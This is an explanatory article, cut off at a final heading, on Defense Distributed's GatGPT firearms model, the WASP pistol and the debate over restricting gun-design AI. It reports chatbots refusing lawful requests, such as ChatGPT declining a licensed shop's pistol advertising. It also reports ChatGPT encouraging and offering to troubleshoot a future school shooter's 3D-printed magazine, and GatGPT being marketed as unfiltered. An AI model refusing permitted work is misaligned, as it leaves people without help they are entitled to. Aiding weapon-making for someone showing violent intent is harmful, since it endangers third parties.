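# Cody Wilson's GatGPT and the first gun presented as designed by AI

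## The October 2026 announcement and its background

GatGPT is an artificial-intelligence model for firearms, developed by Defense Distributed, an organisation in Austin, Texas, that publishes digital gun designs. The organisation first let outsiders try GatGPT in 2023, as a chatbot. In October 2026 Defense Distributed's founder, the gun-rights activist Cody Wilson, presented the model as able to design guns. He showed the technology news site The Verge a small single-shot .22 pistol called the WASP, which he called "the first AI-made gun". The pistol misfired once and then fired twice.

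Wilson emphasized the software over the pistol. He told The Verge that Defense Distributed had made "not an AI-generated gun, but an AI that can generate guns", a remark that Landymore (2026) repeated in *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds Like*, an article for Futurism. One odd-looking pistol adds little, because people have been printing working guns since 2013. A system that produced new working designs for anyone who asked would add much more, but the WASP is the only example of GatGPT's output that Wilson is known to have shown.

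Almost everything publicly known about the demonstration comes from The Verge's article, published by 16 October. Other outlets retold it within days, differing more in tone than in facts. Gizmodo's *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026) treated the demonstration mostly as a joke and likened the WASP to machine-made songs that imitate music without making much sense. Landymore took the model more seriously than the pistol and thought it could be "a huge escalation" in untraceable homemade guns, if it works as Wilson describes. Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* went further and concluded, without a test to support it, that AI help was opening gun-making to anyone with a 3D printer. None of these outlets reports that anyone outside Defense Distributed has designed a gun with GatGPT.

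The fullest retelling is a Russian article on the technology site iXBT, *Первый в мире пистолет, созданный ИИ, распечатали на 3D-принтере* (2026). It reports that Defense Distributed made the WASP at its Austin headquarters after an employee asked GatGPT to rework an existing single-shot pistol. The model proposed a design, and the team approved the plan and produced the parts. *अब AI से बन रही बंदूक!*, from the Hindi news channel Aaj Tak, also describes people setting the task and carrying the proposal forward. Life.ru's *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* adds that a Verge journalist watched the firing. These articles agree because they share a source, so having several of them does not make the account more reliable.

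### Files, printers, models and ghost guns

A design file describes an object's shape digitally, and a 3D printer follows it to build the object in thin layers, usually of plastic. Someone who could not have drawn the part can still print it, and can copy the file and send it to a stranger as easily as a photograph. Much of the dispute over printed guns has therefore been about files. A person with a file still has to print the pieces, assemble them and test whether the gun works.

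A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text or code to produce more of it on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product of this type, and GatGPT's name is a pun on it ("gat" is old slang for a gun). Code can describe a shape, so a language model that writes code can also produce shapes. Engineers use the term text-to-CAD for AI that turns a written request into a computer-aided design (CAD) file. Answering questions about guns is much easier than producing a shape that prints and works, and a system that answers well may still be very bad at design.

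Ghost guns are firearms without serial numbers, made at home or from a kit. Police normally use the serial number to trace a gun through its maker and dealer to the first buyer, so they can't trace a ghost gun this way. The WASP has no serial number. The term covers more than printed guns, and people who make them dislike it. *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine friendly to the hobby, says politicians adopted the label because it sounds spooky.

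Federal law generally does not stop people from making firearms for their own use, with a 3D printer or otherwise, according to NPR Illinois' *Southern Illinois man who printed unregistered 3D guns sentenced to 8 years* (2026). The man in that story went to prison for possessing silencers and certain types of gun that federal law requires owners to register, and a short-barrelled shotgun with its serial number removed. Reason counts 16 states that regulate homemade guns, and some, including Illinois, forbid possession of a printed gun without a serial number.

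### Wilson, the Liberator and DEFCAD

Wilson was born in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1988 and earned a degree in English. He was a law student at the University of Texas when he and a few associates started Defense Distributed in 2012. They planned to raise money for a gun design that anyone could download and print. Wilson called himself a crypto-anarchist, meaning someone who expects encryption and digital money to put people beyond the reach of the state, and he also worked on a Bitcoin wallet.

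Companies tried to stop Wilson before he had made a gun. In September 2012 the printer manufacturer Stratasys learned what he wanted its machine for, cancelled the lease and sent a team to collect it. In December another manufacturer, MakerBot, removed gun-related files from Thingiverse, its public library of printable objects. Wilson and the software entrepreneur Ashley Tyson responded by launching DEFCAD, an online library that hosted the files MakerBot had removed.

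In May 2013 Wilson fired the Liberator, a 3D-printed single-shot pistol, and put its design files online. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded that he take the files down, saying that publishing them might break arms export rules. He complied, but other people already had copies. The demand led to a lawsuit that lasted years. Several of the October 2026 articles remark on the WASP's close resemblance to the Liberator, and Wilson introduced both guns as crude first versions of something that would improve.

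DEFCAD was offline for most of the next five years. The State Department agreed to settle in July 2018, and a group of states promptly sued to keep the files off the internet. Wilson responded by selling them. In *3D-Printed Gun Maker to Sell Blueprints Online, Despite Lawsuits*, a Fortune article, Reints (2018) reported that buyers could name their own price. She quoted Wilson as happy to become "the iTunes of downloadable guns" if he could not be their Napster, the free music-sharing service that record companies' lawsuits had shut down.

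Wilson resigned from Defense Distributed weeks later, after police in Austin issued a warrant for his arrest in September 2018 over an allegation that he had paid a 16-year-old girl for sex. He was in Taiwan, which deported him. Reason reported early in 2019 that Paloma Heindorff had taken over the organisation. In August 2019 Wilson pleaded guilty to a lesser felony, injury to a child, under an agreement that put him on probation for seven years without a final conviction and required him to register as a sex offender during that time. The probation ended early, in November 2022, and the court dismissed the case. He had been back at Defense Distributed since September 2019. Hawking writes that he spent "the next decade" on cryptocurrency ventures instead, which cannot be right, partly because that decade is not over.

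DEFCAD returned in March 2020 as a paid service for vetted users in the United States. In a podcast interview with Marc Beckman, recorded after a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on gun kits, Wilson said export rules still allow only "US persons" to download many of the files, so a lawful site has to pay to check who its users are. Membership cost $60 a year, and he put the number of paying members at six to eight thousand.

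He also called DEFCAD the largest library of its kind, but its size is unclear. Landymore writes of millions of digital guns and gun parts, while older descriptions of the site give a little over 100,000 models across its whole history. The library may have grown, the sources may count differently (a single gun may consist of many files), or one of the figures may be wrong. The library's size matters for GatGPT because Wilson says the model learned from it.

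Meanwhile, printing guns had become a hobby that no longer depended on Wilson. Reason describes designers who publish better and better guns, reviewers who test them, and a movement that has continued after what the magazine calls its founder's downfall. Some of its members openly despise him. They accuse him of taking other people's designs and of informing for the government. He replies that anyone with evidence should present it. One designer has sued in Florida, claiming that DEFCAD copied and sold his work without permission. Wilson told Beckman that the plaintiff had uploaded almost all the disputed files himself, and that printed guns began as an open-source project in which nobody claimed copyright.

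That dispute also applies to GatGPT, because a model trained on DEFCAD has learned largely from the work of people other than Wilson. Some of them would presumably have refused if he had asked to use their work. The coverage of the WASP does not mention whether he asked.

### GatGPT from 2023 to 2026

GatGPT first appeared in September 2023 as a private test. According to a Bitcoin.com News article that Binance reposted, testers joined by invitation, paid $5 and reported on the quality of the answers, and a monthly subscription was to follow. Defense Distributed described the training material as a mixture of open and proprietary firearms files, texts and datasets. At the same time, it published a manifesto, "The Digital Second Amendment", which claimed that the US Constitution's protection of guns extends to AI models.

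The product was more modest than the manifesto. The Weekly Reload Podcast's *A New AI Promises to Help You Build a Gun* (2023), whose host had tried GatGPT early, described it as a chatbot that would discuss what ChatGPT would not, with the same accuracy problems as other chatbots. Wilson's stated plans were largely commercial. He wanted to build an alternative to the big technology companies in search and advertising, and to serve a firearms industry that, in his view, those companies had shut out for a decade. Neither the podcast's summary nor the Bitcoin.com article describes GatGPT as designing a gun.

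The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, keeps a public log of harms and near-harms from AI. Its entry *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) classed the launch as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, which already has. The entry gives the missing safety filters as the reason and records no injury or misuse. An AI system wrote both the summary and the classification from press coverage, so the entry is weak evidence of how dangerous the chatbot was.

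Little is public about the three years that followed. By October 2026, according to Landymore, GatGPT could answer questions about firearms, pick out parts for a build and help a user with no knowledge of guns design one. The first two abilities are roughly what one would expect from an improved version of the 2023 chatbot. The ability to help design a gun is new, and the evidence for it is the WASP and Wilson's description of how that gun came about. The coverage doesn't make clear whether the 2026 model grew out of the earlier one or only shares its name.

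The coverage also does not name the underlying model. "Trained on DEFCAD" could mean at least three things. Defense Distributed might have built a model from scratch, trained an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, run and retrain) further on gun designs, or connected an unmodified model to a searchable copy of the library. The last is not training in the strict sense, though people often call it that.

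Building a model from scratch looks the least likely. Six to eight thousand members at $60 each bring in $360,000 to $480,000 a year. The organisation has other income, including sales since 2014 of a small milling machine for gun parts, but a capable general model costs far more than the membership fees bring in. If GatGPT is built on someone else's model, the source matters because a company that rents out access can cut a customer off, whereas nobody can recall a model that Defense Distributed has already downloaded.

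Several other facts that would help in judging the announcement are missing too:

- whether GatGPT produced a finished design file for the WASP, or a description that employees then turned into one;
- how many designs the team rejected or repaired before this one;
- whether anyone outside the company has examined the model.

iXBT reports that GatGPT is open to a limited number of users, but does not say how many, how Defense Distributed chooses them, or whether they can do what the employee did with the WASP. Wilson has a reason to admit more users, because he expects the designs to improve as the library grows and more people argue with the model over its proposals. As of early December 2026, there was no news that he had admitted more users or that a second gun had followed the first.

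## Wilson's argument for open gun designs and unrestricted AI

Wilson defends GatGPT with much the same argument he has used since the Liberator. He argues that people have a right to firearms, and that this right includes knowing how to make them, because a government that controls the knowledge can decide who gets the guns. In his view, an AI model trained on gun designs is a new way to hold and use that knowledge, so people have a right to the model too. Wilson also makes the practical claim that governments and companies can't suppress gun designs. This claim needs its own evidence, because whether people have a right to the designs is a separate question from whether anyone can suppress them.

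### The right to arms and the knowledge behind it

Wilson told The Verge that access to firearms is a "fundamental human right", a phrase that Landymore and Tom's Hardware both repeat. His claim goes well beyond the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects a right to keep and bear arms in the United States, because a human right would belong equally to someone in Japan. GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology, describes a universal right to bear arms as a central tenet of the wider movement of people who design and print guns. They justify it as self-defence or as a collective safeguard against tyranny.

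The argument from tyranny holds that the government shouldn't decide who has a gun, whereas self-defence only explains why someone might want one. Pratt (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee in April, called the right to arms a "structural safeguard" that keeps the people sovereign. Wilson goes further in his 2016 memoir, *Come and Take It*. He traces the Second Amendment to seventeenth-century English republicans who wanted every landholder to train with arms, in place of an army loyal only to the crown, and he reads it as protecting a citizen's right to "violently abolish the law". On that reading, a gun register gives the government a list of the people who might one day have to resist it, so the usual compromises of gun policy have little appeal.

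Supporters' best recent example comes from Myanmar, where poorly armed rebels used printed guns against the army after the 2021 coup. Zack Clark of the National Association for Gun Rights told Reason that this proves the Second Amendment's purpose is achievable. The magazine also cites a more modest account, in which the rebels used printed guns early on, to train and to ambush soldiers who carried better weapons. The example still helps Wilson's argument, because the rebels had no constitutional right to arms and no gun shop. A design file was very useful to them, more so than it is to an American adult who can legally buy a better gun.

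Wilson is less clear about who holds the right. Beckman asked him about teenagers in New York who had printed guns. Wilson said that many teenagers will probably first handle a pistol because they have a 3D printer, and called this a fact of young life. When Beckman suggested some regulation for young people, Wilson replied that people that age can't buy a gun, and that there are probably good social reasons for this, which he respects. Since they can still make one, he said, "maybe the law should change". If the age limit is justified, someone has to keep the files from teenagers or accept that the limit now has little effect, and Wilson did not say which he would choose.

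The argument then moves from guns to knowledge. Alex Holladay, who runs a site that reviews printed-gun designs, told Reason that a ban on sharing the files would violate the First Amendment, which protects speech, because the files contain only information. American courts have not settled whether that is right, and Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to take up the question. A commentary in Fortune (2018) objected that every file for making a physical object consists of code, so if all code counts as speech, governments can hardly regulate objects at all, a result that libertarians might welcome and others would not. The objection has force because a design file does more than inform its reader, since a printer can follow it for someone who has learned nothing about guns.

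Wilson opposes any control over the files for political reasons. As an essay in the political magazine Compact explains, free access to gun designs threatened the state's monopoly on legitimate violence because anybody could print a Liberator, whether or not anyone did. But a government can restrict one source of knowledge without controlling all of it. American gun magazines were teaching readers to build custom firearms long before 3D printing, and a law against printable files would not affect those magazines or gun shops. The claim that controlling knowledge amounts to controlling the right to bear arms is most convincing in a country that has already closed off the other ways to get a gun or learn to make one.

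### The Digital Second Amendment

Defense Distributed extended the argument to AI in September 2023, in the statement it published with the first GatGPT. It declared that Americans "must have access to compute, databases, and AI models". "Compute" means the processing power that AI needs. Defense Distributed called these weapons of the digital age and said people need them to defend themselves against companies and governments, and to protect their "civic identity and humanity". According to the article that Binance reposted, Defense Distributed also rewrote the amendment, replacing "bear Arms" with "deploy models": "The right of the people to keep and deploy models shall not be infringed."

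In the statement, Defense Distributed made no exception for moderate regulation. It called AI regulation a provocation against American liberty and everyone who advocates it a domestic enemy of the Constitution. It also accused journalists of preparing the public for regulation by warning of a future national security event or suggesting that people can't be trusted to choose their own information.

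Calling models weapons makes the statement more forceful, but it is hard to reconcile with the defence of design files. Wilson's side argues that a file is information, which a government has no more business restricting than a book. Governments do restrict weapons, even in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal gun law can cover some home-assembly kits. Wilson could reply that a model is both a weapon and information, or that Americans have a right to both. He would then need to defend the model under two rights, each with its own limits.

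GatGPT also does not meet the statement's own standard. The word "keep" suggests that people should have the model on their own machines, where nobody can withdraw it. In both 2023 and 2026, Defense Distributed instead chose who could use GatGPT. None of the coverage mentions a release of the model's files. Someone who needs Wilson's permission to use GatGPT depends on him much as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI, except that Wilson allows questions about guns.

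His main complaint against the big AI companies concerns those questions. He told The Weekly Reload Podcast in 2023 that censorship kept ChatGPT from talking about guns and other subjects that OpenAI considers controversial. Tom's Hardware gives a current example, in which Google's Gemini replied that it could not explain how printed guns are designed, made or operated. By contrast, *Does AI Pose a Threat to the 2nd Amendment?* (2026), published in the National Rifle Association's magazine American Rifleman, accuses chatbots of talking about guns too readily and producing propaganda against gun rights when they do.

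"Censorship" usually means that a government has stopped someone from speaking. OpenAI and Google are declining to help with a subject, and people can still read about guns elsewhere. Wilson's use of the word makes more sense if chatbots are becoming the ordinary way to look things up, since a few companies would then decide what most people can easily find out. That worry is reasonable, but it applies more to refusing to discuss gun history or gun law than to refusing to design a pistol. Wilson also told the podcast that the silence he condemns gives GatGPT a potential edge, which would benefit his business.

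Other people have reached similar conclusions without Wilson. *OSD 384*, an essay from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, appeared after open access to Anthropic's Fable model had returned following a 20-day break. The essay accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that it therefore needs regulation. It says people usually defend freedom in technology by appealing to the First Amendment, but that the Second fits better as technology becomes more dangerous. In the essay's reading, the Second Amendment rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be spread widely and that the good it does will deal with the bad. The essay cites the internet, which governments left mostly alone and which produced enormous wealth, and nuclear power, which it says regulation set back by 50 years.

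The essay makes a better argument than the 2023 statement because it acknowledges harm and claims that the benefits are greater. Whether the benefits are greater depends on the technology. The internet's success doesn't show that wider access to gun designs would do more good than harm, and the essay gives no figures for guns or AI. Others have made milder versions of the argument. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, proposes a legal "right to compute" under which new models are presumed lawful while fraud and harassment stay illegal. *The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025), from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also borrows the language of the Second Amendment.

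Beckman asked Wilson whether the principle extends to people using AI to create a virus or to attack a city's hospitals and water supply. Wilson set no limit. He said that researchers and hackers were already using AI to build vicious malware, and that others could easily extend this to biotechnology and weapons. He argued that a ban would leave the capability with the state and deny it to everyone else, and that preventing private use would take so much policing of the internet that the policing would be "the bigger moral crime".

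He has a point about policing. If people can run models on their own computers, a government that wants to stop certain uses has to watch those computers or control who gets the models. But he treats a pistol and an engineered virus alike, even though one person could do more harm with the virus before anyone responds. A reader could accept everything Wilson says about guns and still want to restrict a model that helped people make a virus. In the same answer, he called himself "a bit of an amoralist" and doubted that morality was the right way to frame questions about printed guns, which is hard to reconcile with calling access to them a human right.

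### The claim that suppression is futile

Wilson has said for most of his career that his opponents have already lost. "They can never eradicate the gun from the earth," he told the broadcaster Glenn Beck in 2013, in an interview that Hawking quotes. He predicted in a December 2017 interview with McDaniel, in *Cody Wilson*, that people would eventually be able to make any handgun at home. When states sued over his files in 2018, he told CBS that "you cannot take them back". He now dates the point of no return to about 2015.

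Many people who don't share Wilson's politics agree with him about the files. MPR News' *The right to print arms* (2018) compared removing gun designs from the internet to a game of whack-a-mole. *3D Printed Guns Are Going Mainstream, and Gun Control Can’t Keep Up* (2026), from the gun-rights site AmmoLand, concedes that "bad actors" can misuse printed guns, but argues that future bans on files or printers would not stop determined people and would drive the hobby underground or abroad.

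Hawking answers that people who stand to gain from a technology like to call its spread inevitable, and he sees AI companies and American gun activists doing this. He also says that practically every other country with a functioning government shows that guns need not proliferate. Wilson sells access to gun files, so his motive is a reason to check his claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. Open Source Defense makes a similar complaint about people who want AI regulation, saying they call regulation inevitable to avoid arguing for it. The comparison with other countries is more relevant, although Hawking gives no figures and most of those countries' laws were written with factory-made guns in mind.

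Wilson and Hawking can both be right, because they are talking about different things. Nobody can eliminate every copy of a popular file, but a gun law can work without eliminating every gun. It can still reduce the number of people who get one by making guns slower, more expensive or riskier to obtain. AmmoLand's argument is about "determined people", and many people who might misuse a gun are not especially determined.

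The best evidence that restrictions can work comes from Wilson. Reason reports that the 2025 ruling on home-assembly kits nearly wiped out the market for them. One company that shut down had sold more than 200,000 kits without serial numbers in California alone over six years. "In large part, Biden won this ghost gun fight," Wilson told the magazine. He said people could still make guns, but much of the trade in kits had ended. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, a federal judge struck down the rule that had treated kits like complete guns. The trade may therefore recover, but a recovery caused by a court decision would not show that the rule had been futile.

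Files are harder to restrict than kits. A kit seller needs stock, a way to take payments and a delivery service, and a government can interfere with all of them, whereas a file is almost free to copy. The success against kits is therefore little evidence of whether governments can restrict files already in circulation. GatGPT, as offered so far, is closer to the kit business, because Defense Distributed selects the users and controls access. If the company released the model for download, Wilson's argument about files would apply to it much more fully.

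The spread of printed guns can look technically inevitable partly because of political choices. In WNYC Studios' *The Battle Over 3-D Guns*, recorded during the states' lawsuit over the 2018 settlement, the reporter Andy Greenberg called the suit "kind of a futile gesture" and compared it to trying to stop music piracy. But he added that legislators could pass other kinds of laws, and that the Republican Congress of the time didn't pass gun control. Wilson had long expected a prominent shooting with a printed gun to bring a crackdown. After the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, for which Luigi Mangione faces charges, Wilson told Reason that the crackdown "didn't happen".

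Wilson also gives his opponents more credit than his slogans suggest. He told Beckman that legislators understand printed guns better than he had expected, and that gun-control groups supply them with up-to-date research. He called gun control an "inevitable consequence" of people living close together in cities. If printed guns are also inevitable, the useful question is how much each limits the other.

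He also claims that suppression backfires. He told Beckman that every time someone has shut him down in a big way, more people have joined in, and that YouTube's removal of gun-printing videos makes an uncool hobby look exciting. This is plausible, and he admits that opposition is what keeps him interested. But the rush to download the Liberator came from publicity, before the State Department intervened. Nobody has measured whether restrictions attract more people than they put off.

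### Disputes inside the movement

The people who agree with Wilson about guns do not all accept him as their leader. When Reason interviewed gun designers and builders, several did not want to discuss him, and Holladay said he disliked Wilson personally. They also differ in their politics. Holladay has seen a surge of left-wing newcomers, and AmmoLand describes one designer who mixes far-left memes with a strong belief in gun rights. Wilson told Beckman that mainstream gun owners had distrusted him from the start.

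The most bitter dispute is over ownership. A builder who goes by Lizzie told Reason that designers release their work for free and Wilson then puts it behind a paywall. Designers have demanded that DEFCAD remove certain files, and they claim Wilson could owe up to $37.5 billion for copyright infringement. He has countersued members of a rival group of designers, including Holladay. He says the Florida lawsuit is a competing business's attempt to shut his down.

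Wilson rejects all copyright in gun designs. He says early designers used open-source licences because they make the files harder for governments to control. Registering a copyright means giving the design to a federal office, and he compares this to registering a gun, which he regards as the first step towards confiscation. Critics can answer that he charges for the files himself, though he attributes the fee largely to the cost of export-law checks.

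Wilson's critics want designs to be free of charge but want a say in who republishes them, while Wilson wants nobody to own a design but charges for access to his collection. GatGPT could make the disagreement worse, because its output need not include the name of any designer whose work went into it. "The right to keep and deploy models" does not settle whether Defense Distributed may train a model on files whose designers object.

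Wilson has been accused of informing for the government. He told Beckman that there is no evidence for this, and that people suspect him because he avoided prison while others who print guns now face charges. He did speak to members of Congress in the early years, when a group of pro-gun legislators wanted to understand the technology, and said he would consider advising the government again.

Wilson's rivals face the same opponents in court. California has sued the group that Holladay belongs to. In a press release about the case, the City of San Francisco accused the group of letting minors, people with felony convictions and domestic abusers print guns without background checks. Holladay answers that the files are only information, as Wilson has argued since 2013.

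## The argument for restricting AI that designs guns

San Francisco's complaint about printing without background checks arises because American law mostly screens buyers when a shop sells a gun, and has no equivalent step for a gun that someone makes at home. The main practical obstacle for a person who can't legally buy a gun is therefore the difficulty of making one. Critics of GatGPT object that Wilson is trying to remove that obstacle for everyone.

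### What background checks and serial numbers do

A business that sells guns in the United States needs a federal licence. Before handing over a gun, a licensed dealer normally has to run a background check, which searches government records for anything that legally bars the buyer from owning one. For example, federal law bars people convicted of felonies or domestic violence and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Dealers are also not allowed to sell guns to children.

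Someone who buys a gun online must still collect it from a licensed store, which runs the background check in person, as Defiance.news' *When I worked for Trump, he gave the NRA "veto power"* explains. The federal agency that oversees the gun trade has proposed letting dealers post guns to buyers' homes instead, and expects that nearly 3.3 million buyers a year would eventually use the service. Everytown for Gun Safety, a national gun-control group, opposes the change and argues in *The Trump Administration Is Gutting Our Gun Laws* that traffickers would be harder to detect if buyers never had to enter a shop. A dealer who meets the buyer can notice signs that no database records, such as a companion choosing and paying for the gun.

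The system has large gaps even without printed guns. Federal law doesn't require a check when a private owner sells a gun, though some states do. People also steal guns, or find someone with a clean record to buy one for them. Serial numbers help with some of this. A trace may lead police to the person who bought a gun for someone else, and many traces together can point to particular shops. Everytown has concluded from an analysis of crime guns that a small number of dealers drive illegal trafficking. Guns without serial numbers add almost nothing to such an analysis.

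A gun made at home requires no background check because nobody sells it, and the police usually cannot trace it. A person with a felony conviction who prints a pistol still commits a crime by possessing it, just as if the pistol had come from a shop. But no dealer checks that person's record beforehand, so the police may learn of the gun only after its owner has used it.

The critics' argument is stronger than a general dislike of guns. GatGPT gives little beyond a hobby or some privacy to an adult who can buy a better pistol, but it could give far more to someone whom a shop would turn away. If so, making guns easier to produce at home helps people who are barred from owning them more than people who can buy them legally. Wilson can reply that some of the exclusions are unjust, but he would then be arguing against the rules on who may own a gun, which few American politicians of either party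 want to abolish.

### Wagner's two statements

Justin Wagner, Everytown's senior vice president for law and policy, told The Verge when asked about GatGPT that Wilson wants to "lower the barrier to entry" so that anyone can own a gun, whatever their background-check status or legal eligibility. He said Wilson also wants anyone to be able to design and manufacture weapons, which he called dangerous.

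Wagner's statement that Wilson "admits" this goal is slightly too strong. Wilson calls access to guns a human right, and Landymore reports his claim that he made the WASP through ordinary conversation with GatGPT and that anyone else could do the same, even where state law forbids it. But Wilson also told Beckman that he respected the reasons for keeping guns from teenagers. He has been clearer about wanting everyone to have the means to make a gun than about wanting every excluded person to have one. The difference may not matter much for public safety, since the people he would rather exclude could use the tool too.

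Wagner was much less impressed by the pistol. According to the Greek business site Newmoney.gr, he told The Verge that the WASP was certainly a development but not necessarily a groundbreaking one, because it is one more way to 3D-print a gun. This is compatible with his other statement, which was about Wilson's aim, because a goal can be dangerous even if the person pursuing it has made little progress so far.

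An unoriginal tool can still do harm. Everytown already considered printed guns a problem before GatGPT, and a writer for Reason built a working unregistered handgun in under two hours. Another way to make such guns adds to the problem if it suits people whom the existing ways did not. Some people can follow a finished design without help, but others give up at the first fault and might continue if a chatbot answered their questions. Wagner did not estimate how many people are in the second group.

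He did pass on a remark from a mass shooting survivor who had been shot with a ghost gun. The survivor told him that a person being shot doesn't care whether the gun has a serial number, or whether it came from a printer or a shop. The remark explains why Wagner can object to the WASP even if it isn't clever or well made. It also partly supports the view that printed guns get too much attention, because most American shootings involve factory-made guns, which do the same damage.

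The critics have another reason to act while GatGPT is still unimpressive. Defense Distributed can still add checks or withdraw access, but it could not do either if it published the model's files. Waiting for proof of harm might therefore mean losing the easiest remedy. But this argument applies to almost any new technology, and it justifies only modest restrictions while the only evidence is one pistol.

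### What advocates ask of AI companies

According to Williams (2026), a gun-rights journalist critical of the group, Everytown published recommendations to AI companies on 28 September 2026. That was about two and a half weeks before The Verge's article on the WASP. Everytown's white paper, *Artificially Assisted Gun Violence*, covers the risks of chatbots and preventive steps companies could take. The group said the paper documents a growing risk of gun violence carried out with a chatbot's help. Everytown was therefore targeting products such as ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, rather than a specialist model with a few invited users.

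The rules for Everytown's own chatbot, AskEverytown, suggest what restrictions the group considers workable. The chatbot answers questions about gun violence, research and policy, but Everytown has set it to decline questions that "seem to be seeking to evade gun laws" or to create a dangerous situation. Users who break the rules lose access. These rules restrict the purposes people can use the chatbot for, while leaving them free to discuss guns.

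Such a rule is harder to apply to design. Unlike a question about how to avoid a background check, a request for a pistol design reveals nothing about the person making it, because a hobbyist and a man with a conviction for domestic violence could type the same words. The operator of a model like GatGPT would have to refuse everyone or find out who its users are, as a gun dealer does. Defense Distributed already vets DEFCAD's users because of export rules, but an approved user could still pass a finished design to somebody else.

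Prosecutors have made the most specific demand that bears on homemade guns. On 3 December 2026 a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, as reported in WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. Twenty-one prosecuting attorneys signed, including all five New York City district attorneys. They asked the companies to adopt five safeguards, which together would require them to:

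- block information that could facilitate gun violence, including how to modify firearms illegally, buy a gun without a background check or build an untraceable one;
- switch to a crisis protocol when a user who is interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, and keep it on even if the user then calls the conversation role play;
- have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams;
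- publish their firearm policies in one place, and audit them for as long as the service runs.

Only the demand about untraceable guns would rule out GatGPT's intended use. The others concern people in crisis or planning an attack, and two of the three cases the prosecutors cited were suicides. Members of Congress had taken a similar approach in June, when they wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about the risks of chatbots and asked what the companies were doing to protect the public, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force Press AI* (2026).

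The prosecutors' third case was the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about building and using firearms over the previous eight months. She showed it a photograph of an ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed, and it replied, "That's super cute." When she later described a fault, it offered to help her fix it.

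The case is weak evidence about AI design, because ChatGPT did not design a gun for her and she had printed the magazine before she showed ChatGPT the picture. It is better evidence about AI advice, because a beginner with a faulty part would once have had to work out the problem alone or ask another person, who might have become suspicious. Landymore describes GatGPT as answering any question about firearms, which suggests that the product's chatbot deserves as much scrutiny as the pistol.

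The case also shows why the prosecutors want people to review conversations. OpenAI had closed one of the attacker's accounts in June 2025 over discussions of gun violence, and some of its employees urged the company to alert the authorities, but it did not. Review failed in that case, but OpenAI's staff could at least see the conversations. No reviewer would see them if people could run GatGPT on their own computers.

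None of these requests binds Wilson. The letters went to large companies that might agree in order to protect their reputations, whereas Defense Distributed advertises that it has no such rules. Everytown has therefore also worked on legislation, including the recent New York and California laws on 3D printers.

### The burden on lawful users

Gun-rights writers object that these restrictions burden people who obey the law while criminals get around them. Their best example this autumn is a gun shop in Lima, Ohio. Gennifer Hesseling, who runs it with her husband, told Williams that she had used ChatGPT to write advertisements for more than a year before it refused, in October, to help promote some pistols the shop was about to stock. The sale would have been legal, but ChatGPT told her that her licence made no difference.

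Williams links the refusal to Everytown because OpenAI updated a policy on shopping listings the day after the recommendations appeared. The timing is poor evidence, since a large company rarely reads a report, accepts it and rewrites its rules overnight, and OpenAI's general ban on helping people procure weapons was almost a year old. Much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers about OpenAI's motives, but a chatbot has no special information about those. In *Can AI Developers Be Trusted on 2A Rights?* (2026), a Townhall columnist believes the Hesselings but did not have the same trouble. ChatGPT readily recommended a suppressor for the columnist's rifle and answered questions about transferring a gun within a family.

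Even so, the shop's experience shows that a rule against dangerous help can also block ordinary commerce. The risk grows if advocates seek overly broad restrictions. Everytown told supporters on 5 November that it would press AI companies to restrict "firearm-related content", according to NewsBreak's *Everytown’s Post-Midterm Playbook Targets MSRs, AI Chatbots*, a hostile account whose wording may be broader than Everytown's own. Such content includes hunting advice, safety lessons and the text of gun laws. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that some questions look sinister only in hindsight. Someone who asks how a gun works may be curious, a hunter or worried about self-protection, and people study mass shootings to prevent them.

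A restriction on design could be much narrower. It need not affect a shop's advertisements or a hunter's questions, and a chatbot could still explain the history of the Liberator. Townhall's columnist wants AI to be as neutral as a library, but designing a new pistol for someone goes further than lending them a book on gunsmithing. A narrow rule would still burden hobbyists who design guns legally for their own use.

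Although some criminals ignore such rules, most safety rules, including gun laws, work by making violations more expensive and difficult. A buyer who fails a background check, for instance, can still try to get a gun, but has to find a private seller or a thief, pay and risk arrest. Many of the minors and domestic abusers whom San Francisco worries about have no criminal contacts who could supply one. Some will lose interest or calm down if getting a gun takes weeks.

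Evidence from home-assembly kits offers some support for this reply. Everytown reported that recoveries of ghost guns from Polymer80, a large kit company, had fallen by 43% since 2022, after lawsuits and regulation. But Everytown also reported a rise in 3D-printed firearms in the same announcement, so some people who would have bought kits may have turned to printers.

Restricting AI that designs guns only works if the alternatives are worse. If a beginner can already download a good design and print it in an afternoon, preventing an AI from producing another will stop very few people and barely inconvenience hobbyists. It could still hinder beginners more than skilled designers, who can manage without GatGPT. A restriction would do the most good if the model could take someone with no knowledge of guns from a request to a working pistol, which Wilson says it can do.

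## How much of the gun the AI designed, and how well it worked

An employee of an organisation that has published gun designs since 2013 made the request for the WASP, and colleagues there judged GatGPT's answer and built the gun. The WASP therefore can't show whether GatGPT would take a beginner from a request to a working pistol. It could still be evidence that GatGPT can do some of a gun designer's work, but Wilson has not given most of the details needed to tell how much it did.

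### Who did what

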